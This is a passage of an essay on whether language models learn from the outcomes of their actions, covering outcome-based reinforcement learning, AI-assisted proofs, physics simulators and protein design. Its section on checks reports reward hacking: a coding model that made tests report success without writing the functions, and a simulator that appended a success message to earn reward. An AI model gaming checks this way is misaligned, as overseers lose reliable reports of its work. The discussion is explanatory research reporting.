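In all these cases, any change in the model's behaviour came from reading text. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an especially clear example, an agent that tests its ideas about a game with short bursts of actions, then saves the confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful programs in files. It can reread these files when the original conversation is too long to keep. The agent scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of this year's ARC-AGI-3 competition without adjusting any weights on the test games.

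Files like these make Sutton's complaint matter less in practice, because a lesson can outlast a session if the software keeps the notes and the model reads them again. But the notes preserve only what the model chose to write. If Claude Opus 4.7 had saved its theory about teleporting, it would have started its next attempt with the same mistake. Without notes, even GPT-6 Astra would start a game it had already won with no memory of it, while a person who came back a week later would probably remember what the keys did.

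A program can change a model's weights during use. In test-time training, it adjusts them using the few worked examples in a puzzle before the model attempts the answer. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the method with a score of 53.5 per cent on the first set of ARC puzzles in 2024, a breakthrough at the time. The method meets Sutton's condition in a limited way, since new data change the weights while the system is in use. But it relies on the correct answers supplied with the puzzles, which are not available when running a shop or playing an unfamiliar game.

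A model could train on what it observes without any rewards, as Shrivastava and colleagues' agents did with terminal output. Those agents were trained during development, when researchers could discard a bad result. A model that kept training after release would not have that protection, and Jiang and colleagues cite studies in which new training overwrote older knowledge. Training on a week of selling metal cubes might teach a model to check its costs, but it might also make the model worse at something it previously did well.

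## Training on outcomes instead of examples

Nothing that happened in Claudius's shop changed the model's weights. Before releasing a model, though, developers use the results of its own attempts to update its weights on a very large scale. Sutton's description of a system that mimics people fits pretraining but not training on outcomes, which gives the model no text to copy.

Researchers call the usual form of outcome training "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards." *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model* (2025) traces it to two 2024 projects, DeepSeekMath and Tulu 3, and describes the reward as a right-or-wrong signal from fixed rules. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) contrasts this method with fine-tuning on worked examples, which ties a model to one approved route to the answer. With outcome rewards, the model can try different routes, and training reinforces those that end in a correct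 result.

### One update, worked through

*Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) gives the goal of such training as a formula. Training should make this average as large as possible:

E[r(o, a)]

Here o is the model's output, a is the reference answer and r is the reward. The most widely used method for raising the average reward is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same task.

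Suppose a model is given this problem: "A coat costs £100. The price rises by 20 per cent and then falls by 20 per cent. What does it cost now?" The right answer is £96, because the second 20 per cent comes off £120. £100 is a tempting wrong answer because a rise and an equal fall usually cancel out in ordinary talk. The model makes four attempts, and a program compares each final number with 96.

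| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £96 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | £100 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | £100 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | £96 | 1 | +1 |

The advantage measures how far an attempt beat the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The mean and standard deviation of 1, 0, 0 and 1 are both 0.5, so each success gets (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1 and each failure gets −1. Training then makes the tokens of attempts 1 and 4 more likely and those of attempts 2 and 3 less likely.

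To see the size of the effect, suppose the attempts differ only in whether they take the 20 per cent off £120 or assume that the changes cancel. Let p be the probability of the correct choice and z the number inside the network that sets it, with p = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start, z is 0, so p is 0.5. An attempt that made the correct choice pushes z by its advantage times (1 − p), and an attempt that made the wrong one pushes z by its advantage times −p. Each of the four pushes is +0.5. With a step size of 0.2, z rises to 0.1 and p to about 0.525. Real training makes much smaller changes to billions of weights and repeats this over many tasks.

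If all four attempts fail or all four succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. If only one attempt succeeds, its advantage is about +1.73, so a rare success changes the model more than a common one. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces a wrong step when the final answer happens to be right. StepCodeReasoner tried to fix this by giving credit for intermediate values.

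In this example, training moves the model away from the familiar answer of £100 and towards the one that follows from the arithmetic, without anyone having to explain why £100 is wrong.

### Early examples in code and mathematics

A computer can check a program by running it. RLEF (2024), from Meta, trained Llama 3.1 models on programming contest problems. The model wrote a solution, saw the results of a few public tests and could revise its program twice. The reward depended on further tests that the model never saw. After training, the larger model, with 70 billion weights, solved 40.1 per cent of the test problems, up from 27.5 per cent. When the trained models were given test results from unrelated problems instead, their later attempts helped less, so the models were using the content of the feedback. RLEF suggests that training on outcomes can teach a model to make better use of feedback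 in context.

DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, was the first open example that researchers studied widely. DeepSeek first made an experimental version, R1-Zero, by applying outcome training directly to a pretrained model without showing it any worked solutions. The rewards depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the response had the required format. On the AIME 2024 competition problems, R1-Zero's accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. Its answers grew much longer, and it checked and revised its own steps more often.

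R1-Zero's output also mixed languages and was hard to read, so the released model was trained on some examples as well. Training made rechecking a habit, but the pretraining text already contained plenty of people noticing their own mistakes. R1-Zero was not given examples that taught it to recheck its work on competition problems, but it would have been unlikely to discover this without that text.

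### More ability, or the same answers more often

That last point became the subject of a long dispute. Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they came from, and gave both many attempts at each problem. They used a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt,

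pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Take two problems and two models, with invented numbers. The base model solves problem A 30 per cent of the time and problem B 2 per cent of the time. Training raises A to 90 per cent but drives B down to zero. These are the averages over the two problems:

| Attempts allowed (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

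The trained model is nearly three times as good as the base model on one attempt, but clearly worse on a hundred. Yue and colleagues found this pattern across several sets of maths problems. Trained models did better with few attempts, and base models caught up and overtook them at tens or hundreds of attempts. This suggests that training made the model more likely to give right answers it could already reach, but also made it lose some of the rarer ones. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) similarly concluded that current methods mostly preserve the range of problems a base model can solve.

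One reply is that pass@k gives credit for luck. Every answer in AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63 per cent of the time. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) therefore counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. By that measure, training helped at every value of k. But guessing can't fully explain the earlier results. A hundred random guesses would include the right answer less than 10 per cent of the time, and Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes a set of tests.

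Another reply is that the training had been too short and too narrow. ProRL (2025), from Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion weights for more than 2,000 steps on maths, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some tasks that the starting model failed however many attempts it had, and the gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. The starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, so ProRL tested longer outcome training but not outcome training alone.

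By 2026 the argument had moved to problems that a model never solves, which give ordinary training nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that some outside structure must first make the reward informative, and proposes a curriculum. For example, if a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, less than 2 per cent of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success. If practice on easier problems raises the rate to one in 20, more than half will.

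This also weakens the contrast between adding ability and reweighting old answers. If a solution takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will complete the solution about once in 1,000 attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 per cent, it will succeed about one time in three. The model could already do every step some of the time, but users would now often get a full solution where before they almost never did. *Thinking Sparks!* cites work from 2026 by Morris and others that fits this picture, in which training mostly activates or rearranges what the base model has and adds little new knowledge.

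Reweighting may be just what a model needs to overcome misleading precedent. The chatbots that recommended walking to the car wash already had the relevant fact but gave the familiar answer anyway. Training that rewarded only the right answer could change that without adding any knowledge. The starting model may matter too. *The Invisible Leash* questions whether this training could unlock advanced reasoning in every model, and mentions GPT-2 as an extreme case.

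### Gains from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper from the University of Washington and elsewhere, shows that a higher score after training can easily mislead. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small maths model, with several kinds of reward. Correct rewards raised the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 29.1 percentage points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewards for particular wrong answers raised it by 24.1. Llama and OLMo models gained little from the random and wrong-answer rewards, and some got worse.

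Random rewards carry no information about which answer was right, so the improvement had to come from something already in the model. Qwen often wrote short Python programs as part of its reasoning, without running them, and answers with these programs were right more often than the rest. During training, the share of such answers rose from about 65 per cent to more than 90. The researchers found that GRPO, the training algorithm, favoured whatever the model already tended to do because it limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Without that limit, the effects of random rewards should cancel out over many groups of answers.

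A follow-up, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), found a simpler possible cause, which is that the Qwen model had probably seen the MATH-500 problems in pretraining. Given the first 60 per cent of a problem, it could often complete the rest word for word. On newly generated arithmetic problems, correct rewards helped and random ones did not.

So a higher score after outcome training does not show that the model learned from the outcomes. To test that, an experimenter needs problems written after the model's pretraining, more than one family of models, and ideally a comparison run with random rewards. Many early results came from Qwen models on well-known tests, so they deserve some suspicion.

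### Sutton's exception for mathematics

When Patel brought up models that had won gold at the mathematical Olympiad, Sutton did not dispute the achievement, but said that working out the consequences of mathematical assumptions is very different from modeling the physical world. Mathematics is closer to what AI researchers call planning, where a program already has the rules and searches for a sequence of steps that reaches a goal. He agreed that a model could have a goal in mathematics, which is to find the proof. But he said "the empirical world has to be learned", because no one can deduce what will happen in it from a set of written assumptions.

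The distinction is sound, but mathematics can still be learned from experience. The rules of logic determine which steps are valid, but a model has to learn which of the countless valid steps are worth trying from attempts that succeed and fail. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero was given the rules of chess and learned to play well from the results of its own games. Reinforcement learning researchers count it among their field's great successes.

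Sutton's exception for mathematics also applies to code and board games, because a computer can work out the consequences of a line of code or a move just as it can check a step in a proof. The distinction that matters for training is between results a machine can compute from known rules and results someone has to measure. Training on outcomes does not address Sutton's other complaint, because the model still stops learning when its developers release it.

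### What the proofs of 2026 show

Much stronger evidence came from mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) reports that in May one of the company's models disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about distances between points. In August the company published ten more results on long-standing problems, and in September it released *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its agents took about 88 hours to find the proof.

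Then, on 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the statement of the hypothesis beforehand, two separate tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement, and several independently written checkers accepted the proof. Rubinstein did his own check and found that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

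This refutes the crudest version of the claim about precedent, that a language model can only return what people have already written, because nobody had written this proof. Its correctness also doesn't depend on sounding like a proof, since a checker rejects a familiar-looking step that doesn't follow. People are still working through the argument. By 22 November, Rubinstein's readable guide was 265 pages long and still reduced the hypothesis to 13 statements that it did not prove.

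The proofs do draw on precedent for their methods. The Riemann proof descends from a technique that Sergei Stepanov used for a related problem, and Claude developed it from a simpler setting that Alpöge supplied. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's fluid proof followed a programme that two human mathematicians had laid out. Human mathematicians also draw on earlier methods. Precedent can guide the search for a proof, but it doesn't determine whether the result follows.

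Some of the credit may belong to the checker, since a model that wrote thousands of plausible proofs, nearly all of them wrong, would look brilliant if a program discarded the failures. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 problems with results in OpenAI's next release, out of about 4,000 that the model attempted, or roughly one in 11. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three of the proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs. Selection clearly matters, but OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took only about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, which leaves little room for blind trial and error. Only 21 per cent of the results were counterexamples, which a search could find by testing one case after another. Most were general arguments covering infinitely many cases.

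The proofs are weaker evidence about training because, as with the predictions of tool output, no one outside the companies can tell how much of the ability came from outcome rewards and how much from text.

They provide almost no evidence about whether models track physical consequences. Even the fluid proof, whose subject sounds physical, establishes only what follows from the equations. It shows that they allow a flow to become infinitely fast at a point, which Howlett notes can't happen in a real fluid. Finding out what water does in such conditions requires measurement, and a model could be perfect at working out what equations imply but poor at predicting how water behaves.

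### The check and the purpose behind it

The advantage depends only on the reward. If attempt 4 in the coat example had copied the answer, £96, from a file that someone left open, it would have received the same +1 as attempt 1. Training therefore teaches a model to pass the check, and this serves the task's purpose only as far as the check captures that purpose. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model earns the reward without doing what its designers wanted.

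In March 2025, OpenAI researchers described a model they had trained on programming tasks, rewarding it when its code passed the tests. The model found ways to make the tests report success without writing the functions they were supposed to check. Because these shortcuts earned full reward, training led the model to use them on more tasks. The researchers noticed when they had another model read the first one's written reasoning. The Qwen simulator that learned to add "operation completed successfully" to its output had also learned a shortcut that earned reward.

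A model like this tracks consequences very well, since it has learned exactly which actions lead to a reward. The trouble is that the consequence it tracks is whether its output passes the check. This is nearly the opposite of what the critics describe, because precedent would have led the model to write an ordinary function, as programmers do, and training on results taught it not to.

Even in formal proof, the best protected field, the statement of a problem can differ from what people meant by it. The official wording of the Navier–Stokes prize problem lets a solution include an external force acting on the fluid, and OpenAI's proof relies on a very contrived one. Howlett reports that most experts had wanted an answer without any force, and that three mathematicians soon proved the method could never provide it. The model answered the problem as written, so its training was not at fault,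 and one of the mathematicians behind the method defends the use of a force on the grounds that every known fluid is subject to one. But a checker would also have accepted the proof if the problem had allowed a force by mistake. In November, Tao (2026) listed a new result by Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster that does not need the force, again produced with heavy use of AI, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*.

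Of OpenAI's October results, 42 per cent came with a complete Lean proof. Such a proof guarantees that the formal statement is true, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the original problem. Leech and colleagues found that nobody had yet examined the formal statements for the October results, whereas number theorists had examined the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis long before anyone proved it.

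### Which consequences are cheap to check

Training on outcomes needs an enormous number of attempts, so it works best where a check costs next to nothing.

| Task | How to check a result | Time for one check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem with a known answer | Compare the final number | Far less than a second | Wrong reasoning |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker | Seconds, or hours for a huge proof | A statement that isn't what people meant |
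| Computer program | Run the tests | Seconds to minutes | Anything the tests don't cover |
| New material or drug | Make it and measure it | Days to years | Effects that nobody measured |
| Business or policy decision | Wait and see | Months to years | What would have happened otherwise |

According to *Efficient Reasoning via Reward Model*, a main limit of the method is that rules that can check arithmetic cannot judge a complex task. The problem is worse when outcomes are delayed. If a model makes 5,000 decisions while running a shop for a year and is scored only on the final profit, the basic method gives every decision the same advantage. Telling the good decisions from the bad would take a great many simulated years.

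Models are strongest in the top three rows, as we would expect if they improve most where answers are easy to check. But mathematics and programming also have a vast and unusually exact literature, and LeCun credits next-word prediction itself with the success there. The two explanations are hard to separate because the same fields have both advantages. DeepSeek's result favours the first explanation, since R1-Zero's score on competition problems more than quadrupled with no new text to imitate. Nobody had a comparable check for whether it makes sense to walk to a car wash, and models that could already solve Olympiad problems still gave the familiar answer to that question.

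Developers have several ways to reach the lower rows. Early Experience trained agents to predict the results of their actions, which doesn't require judging whether those actions succeeded. Other developers use a language model to grade the answers, or replace the world with a simulator. Both are cheap because they predict the consequence instead of waiting for it. When the predictions are wrong, training can reward the wrong behaviour, as it did when Lin and colleagues' agent drifted towards proposals that its predictor overrated.

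## Physical problems with and without a simulator or laboratory

A computer can check whether a proof is valid or a program passes its tests, but to find out whether a new protein will stick to its target, someone has to make the protein and measure it. A language model can approach physical problems by reasoning unaided, by having a program simulate the situation and reading the result, or by proposing something that a laboratory makes and tests. Simulators and laboratories can improve the results considerably, but they also make it harder to tell how much of the success is due to the model.

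### Pulleys described in code

Psychologists have long used pulley systems to study how people picture machines. Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, gave similar problems to language models. The problems centre on mechanical advantage, the factor by which a system reduces the force needed to lift a weight. If a rope runs down from the ceiling, under a pulley fixed to the weight, and back up to someone's hand, two lengths of rope share the load and the mechanical advantage is 2. A pull of 50 newtons then lifts a weight of 100 newtons, but the person has to pull two metres of rope to raise it one metre. Passing the rope over another pulley on the ceiling lets the person pull downwards but leaves the advantage at 2, so the number of pulleys is a fair but unreliable guide to mechanical advantage.

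The models never saw a picture. Robertson and Wolff described each system in TikZ, a language for drawing diagrams from coordinates, and added stray parts that belonged to no system. They set three tasks. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Vision | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State the mechanical advantage, from 1 to 5 | 20 | 23.4 | 23.1 | 23.7 | 26.1 |
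| Tell a working system from a jumbled one | 50 | 80.1 | 79.2 | 92.0 | 71.3 |
| Tell a working system from a connected one that can't lift the weight | 50 | not tested | not tested | 46.3 | 55.3 |

On the first task, the models were usually wrong, but their estimates tended to rise with the true value. Robertson and Wolff found that the number of pulleys predicted these estimates best. After controlling for this and the diagrams' other features, they found that the true mechanical advantage helped to predict only GPT-4o's answers. The models mostly ignored irrelevant details, such as rope thickness and ceiling height, so they had picked out a relevant feature. But they seem to have used the number of pulleys as a shortcut instead of working out how the rope carried the load.

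Robertson and Wolff made the jumbled systems by placing the same parts at random. The models usually chose the working system, but often for false reasons. GPT-4's explanation for one choice was that the system had more pulleys, but both systems had three.

The third task is close to a paired test. Both systems had the same parts and looked properly connected, but in one of them pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. Neither model could reliably tell which system worked. GPT-4o scored 55.3 per cent, slightly above chance, but it did not consistently get the same pair right when the working system switched sides, as a model that recognised a working system should. The models could apparently detect disorder in a drawing but could not tell whether a force would reach the weight.

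The format may explain some of the difficulty. People might also struggle to tell from coordinates whether a rope touches a pulley, but Robertson and Wolff did not test them on the code. They also counted an answer as wrong if it called the two systems equal, so a model that guessed could score below 50 per cent.

The four models are old, and no one appears to have published scores on these tasks for 2026 models. The closest recent evidence is the impossible-plans test from the car wash research, in which the best model rejected only slightly more than half of a deliberately difficult set.

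### Adding a physics engine

A physics engine is a program that calculates how objects move from rules such as Newton's laws. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mind's Eye*, connected one called MuJoCo to language models. (They are not the researchers who studied orbits.) One of their questions asks which of two baseballs, dropped from the same height, lands first if one is heavier. GPT-3, a model of the time, chose the heavier ball, as Aristotle would have done. With the physics engine, the process had four steps:

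1. A small language model turned the question into simulation code. "Heavier" became a mass of 10 for one ball and 1 for the other.
2. MuJoCo ran the simulation.
3. A program turned the result into a sentence, such as a hint that both balls take the same time to fall.
4. GPT-3 read the question and the hint, and answered.

Liu and colleagues tested this on about 3,900 questions about motion, friction, falling, throwing, collisions and slopes. They also tried giving GPT-3 hints about the wrong quantity, such as acceleration when the question asked about speed, and hints that stated the opposite of the true result. These are GPT-3's percentages correct:

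| Hint from the simulator | No worked examples in the prompt | Five worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| Correct | 51.9 | 84.2 |
| About the wrong quantity | 30.4 | 54.3 |
| False | 24.6 | 39.6 |

The correct hints raised accuracy by 27.9 percentage points without examples and by 46.0 points with examples. With examples, the hints raised the accuracy of InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with extra training in following instructions, from 68.6 to 99.1 per cent.

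These gains reveal little about GPT-3's grasp of physics, because Liu and colleagues used a physics engine to produce both the hints and the correct answers. A correct hint therefore nearly gave away the answer. They acknowledge that their method relies on the engine for knowledge of physics and on the language model for general reasoning.

The false hints are more informative. Liu and colleagues warn that a bad simulation can be worse for a model than none, but in their table GPT-3 did about as well with false hints as with no hints. A model that copied every hint would presumably have scored close to zero, so GPT-3 must often have given answers that contradicted the false hints. It may have been ignoring hints rather than recognising the false ones, since without examples it also got nearly half the questions wrong when the hint was true.

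### Setting up the simulation

In Mind's Eye, the first step, turning a question into code, was easy. Liu and colleagues trained the small model on 200,000 pairs of questions and code, generated from templates for the same kinds of question as in the test. The questions also specified what to ignore, such as friction or air resistance, so the model never had to work out which features of a situation matter.

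In ordinary problems, deciding what to include in the simulation is often the hard part. Suppose someone asks whether a steel ball or a sheet of paper will reach the floor first. If the model writes a simulation without air, the engine will correctly calculate that they land together, but in a real room the paper lands later. The engine applies its rules only to the objects it is given, so its output won't show that air is missing. The air is an unstated constraint, like the need to have the car at the car wash. A simulator therefore removes errors of calculation but leaves the model responsible for including everything relevant.

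A simulator can also be a learned model. *MindJourney* (2025) describes a system that answers questions about the space shown in a single photograph. Its language model, which can also read images, uses a separate world model to generate views from other positions, then answers using the most useful ones. This improved the accuracy of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, with no further training. But the world model has to fill in what the photograph doesn't show, such as the space behind a sofa, so its output can be wrong in a way that MuJoCo's calculation of a falling ball can't.

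For a design problem with feedback, Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, had a language model adapt neural operators, which are networks that approximate the solutions of physical equations. The model chose the settings for fine-tuning an operator on a new equation, saw how large the resulting errors were, and chose again. In nearly every comparison, it ended with smaller errors than random search or Bayesian optimisation, a standard method that uses past results to estimate which settings are most promising.

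Chan and Mora Jimenez then looked for the source of this success. The model's first choice, made before it saw any score, already ranked near the top of the random choices. Its choice of learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the operator, also depended on the description of the equation. So the model brought useful knowledge to the task. To test whether it also used the scores, they swapped the scores among the settings it had already tried. This changed the next proposal in every case, while writing the same scores differently had no comparable effect overall. The model was therefore responding to what the scores meant, though the changed proposals were not necessarily better.

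### Proteins designed by GPT-6.2

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Many medicines work by binding to a protein in the body, so researchers try to design small proteins that attach to a chosen target. Most recent such work has relied on specialised AI models. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general-purpose models can do much of the design with reasoning and code.

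*GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026) describes the main experiment, in which researchers gave GPT-6.2 the three-dimensional structures of five target proteins and marked where a new protein should attach to each. GPT-6.2 wrote programs that designed shapes to fit. A specialised model, SolubleMPNN, then chose the amino acids for each shape, and other specialised models selected the most promising candidates. OpenAI's partner Onava made 322 of them and found evidence of binding for 35, or 10.9 per cent.

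The 35 successes covered all five targets, with 18 for IL-17A, eight for VEGF-A, five for PD-L1, three for IL-7Rα and one for TrkA. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) gives 19 per cent as the success rate reported in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised model for designing protein shapes. The two rates come from separate projects, so the comparison is rough.

GPT-6.2 proposed how a protein might interact with IL-7Rα, then wrote and ran code to look for shapes and amino acids that would support that interaction. This differs from recalling and copying a known protein. But binding doesn't show that a protein is stable, binds only to its target or has any useful effect in the body.

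In another experiment, GPT-6.2 replaced SolubleMPNN and chose new amino acids for small proteins that already bound their targets. Results again varied by target, with 75 of 88 designs binding MDM2, 26 of 42 binding VEGF-A and 8 of 59 binding PD-1. Among redesigned antibody fragments that target IL-4Rα, 128 of 182 bound. Most of these rates are much higher than 10.9 per cent, as expected when the starting protein already binds.

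GPT-6.2 designed shapes in one experiment and amino acid sequences in the other, but neither experiment tested a protein it had designed from start to finish. According to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges this and also acknowledges that its models are weak at predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence. Of the project's tasks, that prediction comes closest to foreseeing a physical consequence, and the researchers used specialised tools for it when they selected candidates.

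OpenAI also tested its models using only a computer. In MotifBench, where the task is to build a protein around a fixed fragment, an unreleased model succeeded on 43.7 per cent of designs, compared with 27.8 per cent for RFdiffusion and slightly less for GPT-6.2. These results are weaker evidence than the binding tests. OpenAI says that memorisation may have affected some of its benchmarks. OpenAI's *Accelerating life sciences research*, on an earlier project with Retro Biosciences, also described computer-only tests of protein models as "often of limited value", because better scores may not carry over to real use.

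### Six rounds of experiments at Ginkgo

The binding tests measured GPT-6.2's designs after they were finished. In an earlier project with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, the model used the laboratory's results to plan the next experiments. The goal was to make protein more cheaply by cell-free synthesis, which uses the working parts of cells in a liquid mixture instead of living cells. The cost depends on the recipe for that mixture.

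GPT-5 designed reaction mixtures for cell-free protein synthesis, Ginkgo's automated laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 analysed the data and proposed new ones. AINews' *GPT-5 Reduces Cell-Free Protein Synthesis Costs by 40%* reports six rounds of this process, covering more than 36,000 different mixtures. The preprint, *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports a final cost per gram of protein 40 per cent below the best earlier result, and 27 per cent more protein per litre of mixture.

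The two figures make it possible to estimate how much of the saving came from cheaper ingredients. The cost per gram is

cost per gram = cost per litre / grams per litre

If both improvements are measured from the same earlier recipe, the new mixture's cost per litre is 0.60 × 1.27, or about 0.76, of the old one's, which makes it about 24 per cent cheaper. The higher yield alone would have cut the cost per gram by only 21 per cent.

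People chose the goal, built the laboratory and connected it to the model. According to the preprint, the combined system designed and ran the experiments, interpreted the data and formed new hypotheses. Machine Herald (2026), a news site written by AI, reports that the project took six months and used a fluorescent protein as its benchmark, so it is unclear whether the approach would work as well for proteins with medical or industrial uses.

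The 40 per cent figure compares the new recipe with an older one, so it doesn't measure GPT-5 against another way of choosing experiments. A standard optimisation program with the same laboratory and 36,000 reactions might also have found a much cheaper mixture. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, seems to give the experiments much of the credit. According to the summary of his interview in Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, the system succeeded by running experiments around the clock and sharing data across many hypotheses at once, not by being smarter than scientists.

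### Whether models use the laboratory's results

A model given experimental results may not use them. If its training covered the subject well, it may keep making sensible proposals whatever the experiments show. One test is to shuffle the results, so that each experiment is reported with the outcome of another. If the model's later choices are as good as they were with the correct results, the results weren't helping it.

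*LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains* (2025) did this with BioDiscoveryAgent, a system in which a language model chooses the next biological experiments. Both open and proprietary models had useful knowledge of the field, but they did not use the experimental feedback to improve on it. This is nearly what Sutton would predict, since the models' proposals came from what people had written and the outcomes did not affect them.

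A newer study, *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026), found the opposite. It concerns experiments in which researchers alter many genes to find the few that affect a cell in a particular way. When the researchers stopped telling the language models which genes had mattered, every model they tested did worse. The models were therefore learning something from the results, but less efficiently than a network trained specifically to learn from such data. The best arrangement used a language model for the early choices, when there was little data, and the specialised network for the later ones.

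The question was still unsettled in late 2026. In *Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026), a language model supervised a program that learned to rank protein variants from a limited number of measurements. The language model could edit the program and choose which variants to measure next. Across 36 sets of protein data, the program it supervised ranked the variants no better than one with random edits (a difference of −0.008 on the study's scale, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.034 to 0.018). Repeated feedback also had no detectable advantage over a single recommendation.

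That result doesn't prove that feedback was useless, because the language model's edits did improve the ranking when the variants to measure were chosen at random. A model that picks its own experiments also determines its evidence. If it measures only the variants it predicts will do well, it may learn little about the rest and rank them badly.

These studies use different models, tasks and amounts of data, so they don't show a simple trend. They do show that a good result after several rounds doesn't prove that a model learned from those rounds. Chan and Mora Jimenez's swapped scores and the missing results in the gene study are direct evidence of this, but the cost of a recipe at Ginkgo is not.

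### Does the tool hold the knowledge?

A critic could accept these successes but say that the tools supplied the knowledge of physics. Horsman (2026), in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point*, makes this objection to a protein project that Anthropic published in August. Claude designed proteins for 15 targets, and for 14 of them at least one design bound. But it did so by running specialised models that protein designers already use, including RFdiffusion3 and ProteinMPNN. Its prompt also contained about 30,000 tokens of expert advice on which tools to use, which scores to trust and what tends to go wrong. Horsman concludes that Claude had not suddenly learned protein physics, and that the advance was in coordinating the tools through ordinary language.

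The numbers fit this view. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) reports that 354 of Claude's 1,320 designs, about 27 per cent, bound their targets. That is more than twice GPT-6.2's rate, though GPT-6.2 designed the shapes itself while Claude left this to specialised models. The targets and test methods differed, so the gap may have other causes.

The usual reply is that people rely on instruments too. A biologist can't see a protein fold, and no one calls them ignorant for using a structure prediction program. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about Galileo, who is said to have dropped two balls from a tower to see how they fell instead of trusting what others had written. Human protein designers use much the same software as Claude did. Adaptyv, the company that tested Claude's designs, also runs design competitions, and it found that Claude's proteins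 could be produced about as reliably as the best competition entries. Because Claude and the human designers had similar tools, the tools alone can't explain why Claude did well.

This reply is convincing if the question is whether a model with tools can reach results that depend on physical facts. Vonk (2026), in *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab*, observes that the laboratory equipment had no information about a language model's involvement. A persuasive description of a protein doesn't make it bind. But the critics are asking a narrower question about what a model's answers depend on. A system that gets its physics from MuJoCo will follow real consequences wherever MuJoCo does, but that doesn't show what the language model would have predicted without it.

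An experiment could separate the contributions by changing who chooses the designs and whether the results are genuine. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory tests 100 designs in each of six rounds and always uses the same tools to complete and filter them:

| Who chooses the designs | Results sent back | Successes in round 1 | Successes in round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | None | 5 | 5 |
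| Language model | Genuine | 12 | 30 |
| Language model | Shuffled | 12 | 12 |
| Standard optimisation program | Genuine | 5 | 28 |

Here the tools account for five successes in the first round, and the model's own knowledge adds seven. By the sixth round, the genuine results have added another 18. By then the optimisation program, which starts with no knowledge of the subject, has nearly caught up. In this example, the model would be most valuable to a laboratory that could run only one or two rounds.

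First-round success is the best single measure of a model's prior knowledge, because no experiment has yet corrected the model. GPT-6.2's first-round rate was 10.9 per cent, but without the row for random selection we cannot tell how much of that the specialised tools would have achieved with cruder shapes. Expert advice in the prompt can also supply knowledge that the model lacks, and the training data may describe proteins that bind a well-known target. Anthropic partly addressed the training-data problem by including two targets from recent competitions, which Vonk says could hardly have been in the data.

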